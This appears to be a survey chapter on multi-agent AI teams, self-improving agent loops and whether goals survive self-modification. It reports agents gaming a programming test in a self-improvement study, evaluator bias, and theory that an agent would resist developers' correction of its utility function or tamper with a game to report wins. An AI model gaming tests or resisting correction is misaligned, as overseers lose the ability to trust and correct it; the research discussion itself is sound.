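Teams of equals did best on web research, with a gain of 9.2%, and on office tasks, with a gain of 5.6%. Averaged over every task and structure, working in a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

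The logs show why the results for financial analysis and Minecraft differed so much. Agents can study different parts of a company's finances separately. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads official filings and a third works out how the merger would affect operations. The lead agent then combines their findings. A single agent with the same budget worked through the sources one after another and covered too few of them. More than half of the gain appeared even when the agents had no contact with each other, so the gain came mainly from dividing the search.

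A single agent can make a stone wall in Minecraft by looking up the recipe and placing six blocks on a grid. A team split this task among three agents, with one looking up the recipe, another checking the inventory and a third making the wall. The first two jobs were unnecessary because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages and had less left for planning.

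Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts the best structure from features of the task and the model. It was right for 87% of the combinations they held back for testing, compared with 20% for a random choice. It predicts a system's performance less accurately, explaining only about 37% of the variation.

One rule they take from the equation is that extra agents do harm once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is plausible, because a strong agent leaves less to gain and coordination takes just as much work. But the table has exceptions. A single agent completed 62.9% of the office tasks, and a team of equals did better. On the command-line tasks a single agent completed only 34.4%, yet adding a lead agent lowered the score. Whether the work divides into separate parts seems to be a better guide to whether extra agents will help.

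Kim and colleagues estimate from the logs that errors multiplied 17.2-fold among separate agents but only 4.4-fold under a lead agent that could check the work. These figures concern extra work caused by poor coordination. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent, and the error figures didn't help to predict performance once the equation included the other measurements. A lead agent that checks work is probably useful, but this study doesn't show that checking explains the differences in the table.

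Equal budgets make the study's comparison fair to the single agent, but many owners have other concerns. A single agent may use a budget better than a team and still be too slow, or it may stop improving before it has spent the money. It can then make sense to add agents, even if each contributes less than the first. The largest teams in the study had four members, so its results are also weak evidence of how a thousand agents would perform.

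### One agent for everyone, or one agent each

In all the teams described so far, the agents shared a goal. In a population, agents serve different principals, whose interests may conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) presents 77 scenarios in which several people need the same limited resource. In one version a single agent serves everybody, and in another each person has their own agent and the agents can message each other. The researchers tested up to five models, and the table gives the scores for two of them.

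| What the users share | Measure | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, one each | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, one each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for merging code | share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar, facts spread over several calls | patients booked in time | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

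In a fourth setting, groups of people made shared plans, such as ordering food or booking a place to stay, and one person in each group had a special request. The single agent honored the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

The causes differed between settings. In the computing budget setting, nobody took charge of deciding which jobs mattered most. As the number of users rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent with instructions to rank jobs by value fixed this for the smaller groups, which then did better than the single agent. The lead agent also helped groups of sixteen, but they still did worse than the single agent.

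In the shared orders, the agents communicated, but often too late. Agents sent the message about the special request in at least 94% of cases, but the agent that placed the order had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time. The researchers then reran failed orders. When the software blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed orders came out right, compared with 46% without this block. Putting a lead agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference here.

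The clinic was fully booked, so an agent with an urgent patient had to take a routine patient's slot and rebook that patient. In the version where facts were scattered among the agents, Paliskara and colleagues found that at least one agent held all the necessary information in 80% of the cases that Opus 5 missed. The agents often booked a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. Across all the clinic scenarios, groups without direct messages did as well as or better than groups with them for four of the five models, perhaps because they could still read the shared patient notes. Clear instructions about when to move an appointment raised the score of Opus 5's groups from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%, though a single agent with the same instructions might have improved too.

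Anthropic found a related weakness in groups that shared a goal. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were spread among them. One agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups running on Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, but groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

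A single agent that sees everything is thus a strong alternative to a group, but people can't always use one. The student who wants a used car, for instance, can't safely share an agent with the dealer. The scores in *Worse Together* also measure results for the whole group, but someone whose job has low priority may do better with an agent that argues for it, even if the group does worse as a result.

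### Naam's case against a million agents

These results bear on whether copying agents could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. Some forecasters expect it to, if copying is cheap enough for a laboratory to put millions of agents to work on AI research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Naam (2026) argues that these forecasters overestimate what copies can do. Naam defines intelligence by the difficulty of the problems a system can solve, and argues that adding agents helps a system solve many problems faster but does much less to help it solve harder ones. The gains on hard problems shrink quickly as agents are added and may stop. Naam concedes that there is less experimental data than one would like.

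The experiments support the premise about speed. The second Fermat proof was nine times faster than the first, even if the larger team accounts for only part of the speedup, and Ord's four agents could finish in half the time.

Evidence is mixed on whether extra agents add much intelligence. A fantasy game made by eighty agents was no better than one made by ten, and teams given the same budget as a single agent did no better on average. But in financial analysis, teams answered many more questions correctly than a single agent on the same budget, so the benefit was not just speed. OpenAI also used many agents working together to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. No one has published a comparison with a single agent on that problem, so it isn't clear whether solving it required many agents.

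Speed and intelligence are also hard to separate in practice. If a laboratory wants a proof by the end of the week, an agent that would take three years can't provide it, but a team that finishes in 28.7 hours can. Naam's distinction works best for problems that need one new idea, where a thousand agents may all fail for the same reason.

There is good evidence of diminishing returns in the teams that researchers have tested. As groups grew, fewer of Sonnet 5's agents took part, and the older models merged a smaller share of their work. But a lead agent removed much of the loss in one setting, and a simple rule about reading messages did so in another. Sonnet 5 also coordinated 80 agents on shared code far better than Sonnet 4.6 had. These results suggest that the decline comes more from poor organisation, which developers can improve, than from a fixed property of large groups.

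Naam also points to OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. This gap fits the formula if experiments must wait for scarce computers or for people's decisions. It is weaker evidence about swarms, because the company may have used many of those tokens for work that isn't counted as experiments.

Of the premises, the admission that there is little data has the strongest support. None of these studies varied the number of agents from one to a thousand while keeping the same model and the same hard problem. The controlled study used at most four agents, and the run with a thousand had no smaller team for comparison.

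Others draw more dramatic conclusions from similar evidence. According to Clark, Ord had hoped that agents would get in each other's way more than they do, because that would make an intelligence explosion less likely. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, expects better methods for using many agents to let models get better results from more computing, well beyond the amounts they used in training. The progress between model generations in the game experiment is consistent with this forecast.

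The disagreement is partly about whether the limits on teamwork can change. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* treats this as a separate term in the theory of self-improvement. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, how strongly research responds to extra effort, and how quickly better technology raises the limit on parallel work. A million agents that all wait for one slow training run would hardly speed up research. They could do much more if some of them found a way to test ideas on small models first.

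## How systems of agents improve themselves

People designed most of the teams described so far. Some systems now look for better designs themselves, and nearly all of them do so by repeatedly proposing a change, testing it, and keeping or discarding it. Suppose a team of programming agents solves 20 of 50 practice tasks. Its logs show that agents often rewrite a whole file to change one line, so one of them writes a tool that edits single lines. With the tool, the team solves 24 of the tasks, so it keeps the tool and builds its next change on the new version.

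The main designs differ in what the loop can change and in what decides whether a change survives.

| Design | What the loop changes | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine (2003) | any part of its own code | a proof that the change is useful |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (2025) | its code, tools and subagents | benchmark score, cost and time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | the code of many variants in an archive | benchmark score |
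| Group-Evolving Agents (2026) | the code of a group that shares its experience | benchmark score and novelty |
| Hyperagents (2026) | the code, including the part that proposes edits | benchmark score |
| Multi-agent self-supervision (2026) | a team's workflow, then the model's weights | the model's own judgement |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine (2026) | the agents and their evaluators | evaluators that change between phases |

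### Proof before change

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The proof starts from axioms about the machine's hardware, current code, environment and utility function, which is typically the expected sum of its future rewards. While the machine does its ordinary work, part of the program searches for a proof that switching to new code now has higher expected utility than keeping the current code.

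A machine that keeps its present code can continue searching for better rewrites. Suppose a route planner finds a rewrite that saves five minutes per route but deletes the part that looks for further rewrites. If more searching would probably save thirty minutes per route, switching now is worse than waiting, so the planner can't prove that it should switch. Schmidhuber shows that any change the machine makes is therefore the best available to it, given its axioms and resources.

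The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time on many provable ones. Language-model agents can't meet this requirement in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests, which ought to help a programming agent but may confuse one that was set up to work differently. The only practical way to find out is to try it.

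### Testing instead of proving

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built a system that tries its changes out. It starts as a lead agent with three subagents, some basic tools, and an overseer model that checks for agents that are stuck. In each round, the best version so far reads the records of earlier versions, chooses an improvement and writes the code for it. The new version then takes a set of benchmarks. Its utility is

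U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

where cost and time are per problem and count only up to $10 and 300 seconds. A version that solves 40% of problems at $2 and 120 seconds each gets 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.55. A version that solves 50% at $6 and 240 seconds gets only 0.40, so the system would prefer the first.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in model use, the system's score on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults, rose from 17% to 53%. The rise was uneven, with scores of 47% in round 9, 27% in round 13 and 53% in round 14. On 50 problems, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven percentage points, so luck may explain some of the swings but not the whole rise. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which mattered because the agents had only five minutes per problem. The system found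 little to improve on mathematics and science questions, where the underlying models already did well.

Robeyns and colleagues also noticed that early ideas shaped later ones. A run that began with a poor idea, such as storing copies of open files, tended to keep producing variations of it. The Darwin Gödel Machine reduces this problem by keeping an archive of every variant that can still edit code. Any variant in the archive can become the parent of a new one, but those with higher scores and fewer working offspring are more likely to be chosen. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents, so a system that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

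In 80 rounds, the Darwin Gödel Machine improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages. The underlying language model stayed the same. The agents wrote tools that view and edit parts of files, and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and has a model choose the best. These changes also helped when the agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search. With that model, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

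### Groups that learn together

Variants on separate branches of the archive never learn from each other. One might invent a better search tool and another a better way of running tests, but no descendant inherits both. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the group the unit that evolves. All the parents in a group pool their past code changes, an attempt at a task they failed, and the logs of what went wrong. Each parent reads the whole pool and then edits its own code, so the group produces a new group of the same size.

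The system picks parents by

performance × √novelty

where novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets its most similar neighbours solve. An agent that solves 60% of tasks and has a novelty of 0.04 scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. One that solves 50% and has a novelty of 0.16 scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and becomes a parent first, because it probably knows something the others don't.

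The best evolved agents solved 71.0% of SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% of Polyglot. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that used the same models and produced about as many agents reached 56.7% and 68.3%. This comparison is more informative than the group's rise on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 71.0%, because Weng and colleagues switched both systems to a stronger model partway through. Sharing also helped the agents repair faults in their own framework, which took them 1.4 rounds on average, compared with five for agents that evolved separately. But each group had only two members, so it's unclear how well the method would work with a hundred.

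Sharing can also fail, especially when agents have different goals. *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jaques, 2026) studied populations in which each agent pursued its own reward and chose whether and from whom to copy. Searching, copying and acting all used the same token budget. In controlled environments, three language models that could copy others earned less reward per token than models that learned alone, because they explored too narrowly or used up their tokens before acting. When the models could write and revise their own skills, copying helped one of them find useful skills sooner, but that model did no better than independent learners with the same number of tokens. Copying also left the population relying on fewer independent discoveries.

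The two results are compatible because Weng and colleagues gave every agent the whole pool and compared the methods using equal numbers of agents, whereas Jaques made agents spend tokens on what they learned. A developer whose agents share a goal can order them to share their logs, but agents that serve different principals have to decide whether copying is worth the tokens.

### Editing the editor

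The Darwin Gödel Machine can change almost everything about an agent except the procedure that decides what to improve next. People wrote that procedure for programming tasks, where the skill under test is also the skill needed to edit the agent. In other domains the two skills differ, so getting better at writing poetry, for example, doesn't make an agent better at rewriting its own code.

A hyperagent combines an agent that does the task with an editor that can rewrite both that agent and itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let such systems evolve on two jobs: predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. They then applied the evolved systems to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. To test the editors alone, they prevented further changes to each editor and gave it 50 rounds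 to improve a task agent. The table shows the median gain in accuracy over five runs.

| | Original editor | Evolved editor |
|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Evolved task agent | 0.10 | 0.63 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the editor. The evolved editors kept records of each version's score and notes on what had worked. In one note, an editor wrote that version 55 judged papers most accurately but rejected too many, that version 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine the two. The gains look larger than they are, because the task agents scored zero at first, partly because they didn't give answers in the required format. Even so, the original editor had the same chance to fix this and usually didn't.

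### One model in every role

All these systems leave the language model's weights alone. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, change them too. A single model, Qwen3.6-27B, does the work, judges it and redesigns the team. One cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a workflow for a research task, such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices. The workflow sets out which subagents the lead agent should call, in what order, and what each must hand back.
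2. Copies of the model carry out the workflow. The model compares the result with the best one so far, explains its verdict and writes a new workflow in the light of its comments. It repeats this step about ten times.
3. Using the best workflow for each task, the model does the task 18 times and ranks the results in a tournament. The records of the best 15 runs become training data, but the researchers' software deletes the workflow from the opening prompt. Fine-tuning on these records teaches the model to organise a team without being told how.
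4. The fine-tuned model takes over every role, and the cycle starts again.

The first cycle used eight tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which yielded 119 records. When given a task but no workflow, the original model successfully passed work to a subagent in 1 of 110 runs. It did so in 48 runs after one cycle and in 87 after two.

After two cycles, the model's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times as high on four public benchmarks of research work. This ratio can rise because the model scores higher or because it writes less. On a benchmark of machine-learning research, the raw score rose from 1.58 to 2.40. On the data-analysis benchmark DSBench, the raw score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain per token came from shorter output. On command-line tasks, which were further from the training material, the score fell from 37.3 to 35.2, about as much as it varied between runs.

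Records of teamwork also seem to be better training data than records of agents working alone. Outside judges preferred a model trained on team records to the original model 68.3% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a model trained on about 1.4 times as many tokens from single agents. However, four of the five tasks in this comparison were tasks used in training. The judges also preferred the teams' original work to the single agents' work, so the model trained on team records may have learned more simply because it had better examples.

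### The test as a ceiling

A self-improvement loop can improve only what its test can detect. If a team of agents already solves all 50 practice tasks, the test can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) reports one run in which performance rose for a few rounds and then stayed level, while the loop continued to round 40.

A system can also raise its test scores without getting much better at the work the tests are meant to measure. To discourage this, the method in *RRSI* (Lee, 2026) screens out edits that suit only one benchmark. Even with this screening, systems gained up to 14.1 points on the tasks they evolved against but only up to 4.7 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

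An agent can even improve on a test while getting worse at its job. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves this for tests with a time limit. Suppose an agent can solve ten tasks, four within the limit and six only with more time. Each edit lets it solve one new task within the limit but breaks two of the slow ones, so its test score rises while the total number of tasks it can solve falls.

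| | Start | After 1 edit | After 2 edits | After 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved within the limit | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Tasks solved with enough time | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

The loop accepts every edit because each one raises the measured score, which can happen without any cheating. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the losses that this score misses, and would take less time than extending the limit in every round.

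Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, propose letting the evaluator change as well. The name comes from the hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. The system divides the search into phases and uses one evaluator to score all the agents within a phase, so their scores are comparable. During the phase, it also tests that evaluator against rivals on examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. If a rival does better, the rival takes over at the end of the phase, and the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator.

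Erasing the old scores matters because an agent with high scores from a lenient evaluator would otherwise stay ahead of one with lower scores from a strict evaluator. When Iacob and colleagues kept the old scores, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the agents' ranking.

The clearest evidence for the method comes from programming, where the agents also had ordinary tests to pass. On the benchmark DeepSWE, agents that evolved alongside a code reviewer solved 82.1% of tasks they had not seen during the search, compared with 75.0% for agents that evolved under fixed tests. The search with fixed tests stopped finding better agents, while the search with the reviewer kept finding them. Both groups of agents used GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which solved 68.8% by itself.

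The evidence is weaker where there was no objective test. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the evolved writer's papers and 21.8% of those by a comparison writer that evolved under a fixed reviewer. The two searches used similar resources. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the evolved writer, but without that reviewer the rates were still 42% and 26%. The reviewers' disagreement is a bigger problem. One accepted 2% of the evolved writer's papers and another 81%, so the average is poor evidence that the papers were good. In proof writing, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

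The Red Queen method raises the limit on how far agents can improve but does not remove it, because evaluators still need examples that people or tests have marked correctly. These examples will run out if agents start to produce work that neither people nor tests can mark.

### What happens when a system judges itself

*Generalized Agent Iteration* (Yuan, 2026) sorts self-improving systems by whether the improver is part of the agent and whether the standard it has to meet comes from outside. The Red Queen system has an outside standard, because human decisions and tests determine which evaluator takes over. The model that Lee and colleagues studied has no outside standard during training, because the model itself determines which workflow is best and which records to learn from.

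Such a system can work on problems that have no answer key. People would need a long time to mark thousands of research reports, and they may eventually be unable to tell which of two reports is better. A model can compare them immediately, and it can get better at comparing as it improves. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge the same work, without showing their verdicts to the system. The model agreed with these two judges 73% of the time before training, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, though its training included no examples chosen to teach it to judge.

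The judge and the worker may make the same mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly accepts a trading strategy as sound if it made money in one good year. It will design a workflow that tests strategies on one year of prices, approve the resulting reports, and then train itself on them. More rounds will reinforce the mistake, and adding ten copies of the model as reviewers won't help. The outside models reduce this risk only if they make different mistakes, since models can agree and still be wrong.

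Judges can also prefer work like their own. In the Red Queen experiments, a reviewer that evolved without the new method accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by collecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted and rewarding later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates but was less accurate overall than the lenient one. People also had to notice the bias before they could correct it.

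Self-improvement can make agents less likely to game their tests. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often agents raised their score on a programming task without doing what the task was for. The first agent did this in 55% of cases, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%. A human-built agent did it in 39%. The self-improvement loop had never selected agents on this kind of task, so the change in their honesty was a side effect. In another system, such a side effect could be harmful, for example by weakening the model's safety training.

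Judging may not be the hardest part of self-improvement, at least for now. Lee and colleagues found that replacing only the evaluator with the stronger GPT-5.5 sped up the search for good workflows less than replacing the workflow writer as well. Developers could therefore remove much of the risk by using an independent judge, while still leaving the model to come up with the ideas.

### Which gains compound

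Gains compound when each one helps to produce the next, as Yampolskiy's recursive self-improvement requires. A system that gains three points every round is improving, but one whose gains rise from 3 to 3.3 to 3.6 points may also be getting better at improving. A rising score alone can't establish this, because a fixed improver may have had more time. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) calls for a stricter test, in which a new improver must produce better systems than the old one when both have the same starting point and budget.

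The Self-Improving Coding Agent and Group-Evolving Agents each got better at their tasks over a single search. The gains could have come from the system becoming better at improving itself, from a longer search, or from a better method of sharing, and the results don't show which. The Red Queen system kept improving after its rival had stalled, but its rate of improvement didn't increase.

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that evolved agents were better editors than the original agent, since progress tapered off quickly when Zhang and colleagues had the original write all the edits. The hyperagents provide clearer evidence, because their evolved editors did far better than the original with the same 50 rounds. But this was a single gain in the ability to improve. Most of the evolved editors' head start disappeared when the editors could keep changing for 200 rounds. Systems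 that started with evolved editors reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could be chance.

Multi-agent self-supervision comes closest to compounding. After one cycle, the model designed workflows that beat the original model's in 64% of comparisons, even when the original model carried out both, so it had become a better designer of teams. The second cycle also brought a larger gain than the first. On three tasks outside the training set, the judges preferred the first new model to the original 53.9% of the time, and the second to the first 60.8% of the time. Compounding gains would produce this pattern, but two cycles and three tasks are too few to establish a trend. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) similarly concludes that, across the wider field, some systems improve how they produce updates in limited settings, but none has been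 shown to accelerate reliably.

People also still wrote the training algorithm in every one of these systems. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) tested whether agents could improve the training algorithm in ten research projects, using a scale on which the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result scores 1.0. The agents averaged 0.166, and the best system reached 0.250. Among submissions that changed anything, more than half did not change how the model learns, and those averaged 0.126, compared with 0.226 for the rest. The share that did change how the model learns rose from 8% to 64% with more reasoning effort, so part of the shortfall came from agents not attempting such changes.

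## Whether goals survive self-modification, copying and delegation

The loops that improve today's agents keep a change if it raises a score, and they rarely check for other effects. A team of programming agents might adopt notes that speed up its work but also make it more willing to write malicious code. Some theorists expect advanced systems to solve this problem themselves. They think a capable agent will check each proposed change against its goals and refuse any that would alter them.

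### The argument that agents protect their goals

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. Suppose a robot wants only to win games of chess and wins 1,000 a year. Someone offers to make it want to win at checkers too, after which it would win 500 games of each. The changed robot would be satisfied with its 1,000 wins, but the robot judges the offer by its present goal, under which it would lose 500 wins, so it refuses. In a 2007 talk, Omohundro compared this to a person deciding whether to try crack cocaine. They might be blissful as an addict, but their present self does not count that as a reason to try it.

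Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "goal-content integrity" to mean an agent's tendency to preserve its final goals. The tendency doesn't extend to the means of reaching them, so an agent that wants to cure a disease will readily give up on a drug that fails. Bostrom also thinks that for software, keeping a goal matters more than keeping any particular body or program, since a program can make exact copies of itself. Agents that swap memories and skills might come to resemble a "functional soup", in which goals are easier to track over time than individuals.

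The argument has three premises:

- The agent judges a change by its present goals.
- It foresees how the change will affect its later behaviour.
- A successor with different goals would serve the present goals less well.

An agent that meets all three conditions will refuse to change its goals. The premises of this argument are much less certain than its logic.

### When changing goals pays

A system can sometimes serve its present goals best through a successor with different ones. Omohundro allowed for this, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives some cases. A system that has become very poor might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products. A system that has lost a war might accept new goals that preserve some of its old ones rather than be completely destroyed. Likewise, if the chess robot's owner will scrap it unless it takes up checkers, the robot does better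 to agree and win 500 chess games a year than to win none.

Bostrom lists four more reasons an agent might change its final goals. It might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they'll trade with it. It might change its goals because others care what they are. It might have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might delete part of its utility function to save space. For example, a delivery robot in Cairo might have detailed preferences about driving in snow, and storing them might reduce its utility by 1 unit a year. If the preferences would be worth 100 units in a snowy year, and one year in 10,000 is snowy, they add an average of 0.01 units a year, so the robot gains by deleting them.

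Omohundro considered the exceptions rare. That is plausible for an agent by itself, but most of the exceptions involve another party, such as a buyer, a conqueror or a trading partner, and agents in a collective deal with others all the time. Two agents that trade away their vetoes, or that build one of Critch's machines with shifting weights, each give up control by their own utility function because they expect to gain from the joint one. The argument for goal protection is therefore less predictive for a member of a population than for an agent with nobody to bargain with. An agent that really has taken on a new goal to win a contract will also still have that goal when the contract ends.

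### How an agent values its future self

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined the other two premises mathematically. In their model, every action has two parts. One is something the agent does in the world, and the other is its choice of the utility function or policy it will use at the next step. The value of a plan is the expected value of

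u(step 1) + γ u(step 2) + γ² u(step 3) + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. To calculate this, the agent needs to know which utility function to apply to the later steps and how it will behave in them.

In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface, and a bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Assume that ten games remain and that the discount γ can be ignored. The agent would win six games if it kept its original utility function and none if it replaced it, because it would no longer care which moves it made. The table shows how three kinds of agent would evaluate the choice.

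| Agent | Scores later games by | Expects later moves from | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | its present utility function | the policy it will have then | 6 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent is indifferent to such a change because it doesn't realise that the change will affect how it acts, so it might ruin itself by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to keep its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are equally good by its original utility function. An earlier proof, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies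 itself only when it strictly gains. Everitt and colleagues don't need that assumption, so their result also covers changes that the agent makes out of indifference.

They conclude that self-modification is harmless "if and only if" an agent evaluates its future in the realistic way. "Only if" is a little strong, since an ignorant agent might be lucky and never make a bad change. "Harmless" here means harmless according to the original utility function. If the developers got that function wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also turn off its own learning if learning would change its utility function. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent that leaves its utility function alone but tampers with the chess program to make it report wins.

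Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and they name this as the next assumption to relax. The assumption is far from true of current systems. A coding agent that rewrites its own tools is closest in this respect to the ignorant agent, because it keeps an edit when its benchmark score goes up, without predicting how the edited agent will behave in situations the benchmark leaves out.

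### Why an agent can't prove that its successor is safe

People want self-improving systems to build successors that find solutions the present system can't. This means the present system can't predict everything a successor will do and check each action in advance. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes the Vingean principle that an agent has to be able to trust a successor by reasoning about its general properties, without knowing in advance what it will do.

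In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this is a serious problem for agents that rely on proof. Suppose a maintenance agent acts only when it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, and it would like to reason like this:

1. The successor will do only what it has proved safe in T.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
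3. So whatever the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code, but it can't establish the second. Because the agent reasons in T, T would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It shows that, for any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P.

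To see why, let P be "it is safe to delete the backups", and suppose that T trusts itself about P in this way. Logicians know how to construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then P is true". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose T proves S. T can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it has proved S. Combining this with what S means, T proves P.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it knows that if it proves S, it proves P. Because it trusts itself about P, it concludes that if it proves S, then P is true.
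3. That conclusion is S itself, so T has now proved S.
4. T checks this proof, applies S, and concludes that P is true.

T has "proved" that deleting the backups is safe without using any information about the backups. The same steps would let any system that trusted all its own proofs prove any statement, including 0 = 1, so no consistent system can trust all its own proofs.

An agent can still place some trust in a successor that reasons in a weaker system than its own. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. An agent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T, but not one that uses T₁. If an agent starts with three such assumptions stacked, its successor can have two, the next can have one, and the one after that has none and can't approve another agent like itself. Each generation has to accept fewer proofs than the last, when a self-improving system needs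 to accept more.

### Ways round the obstacle

One response to the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem is to change the logic. The theorem depends on self-referential sentences and on three rules about what a system can prove about its own proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these rules, together with standard assumptions about knowledge or belief, lead to a contradiction. It presents two logics that avoid the obstacle and still give a defensible account of how people know and believe things. Any such logic must drop or weaken one of the usual assumptions, so its usefulness depends on whether a self-improving agent can do without that assumption.

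Another response is to stop requiring proofs. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on this by studying agents that maximise expected utility and asking when a set of properties "tiles", meaning that an agent with those properties would not choose to change them in its later self.

Many agents fail this test because of how they make decisions, even if their goals never change. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for $10. If it lands tails, they give the agent $100, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying loses $10 and gains nothing. An agent that would refuse at that point has a reason to rewrite itself before the toss so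 that it will pay. An agent that follows updateless decision theory takes the action it would have wanted to commit to in advance, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself.

Coordination between an agent and its copies can cause the same trouble. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, pressing red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4 on average and pressing green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2. It may therefore press red twice and miss the $10. An agent that chose its whole policy at once would press green twice, so an agent that decides one step at a time has a reason to modify itself to choose whole policies instead.

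Demski and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its rewards depend on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent works everything out in advance, so it never has to trust a later self that knows more. They also prove a result for agents that decide one step at a time, assuming that there are no traps like the two buttons, that each self-modification changes only one choice, and that the agent can estimate the value of its best later action without knowing what that action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you've found it. *Tiling Without Omniscience* proposes allowing errors in these estimates, as long as the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

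The field is very small. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski writes that he knew of nobody else from the earlier research on tiling who was still working on the subject. Demski had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem, because results about probability seemed strong enough and relied on less suspicious solutions. Demski did not expect the theorems to give concrete, non-obvious advice for a long time.

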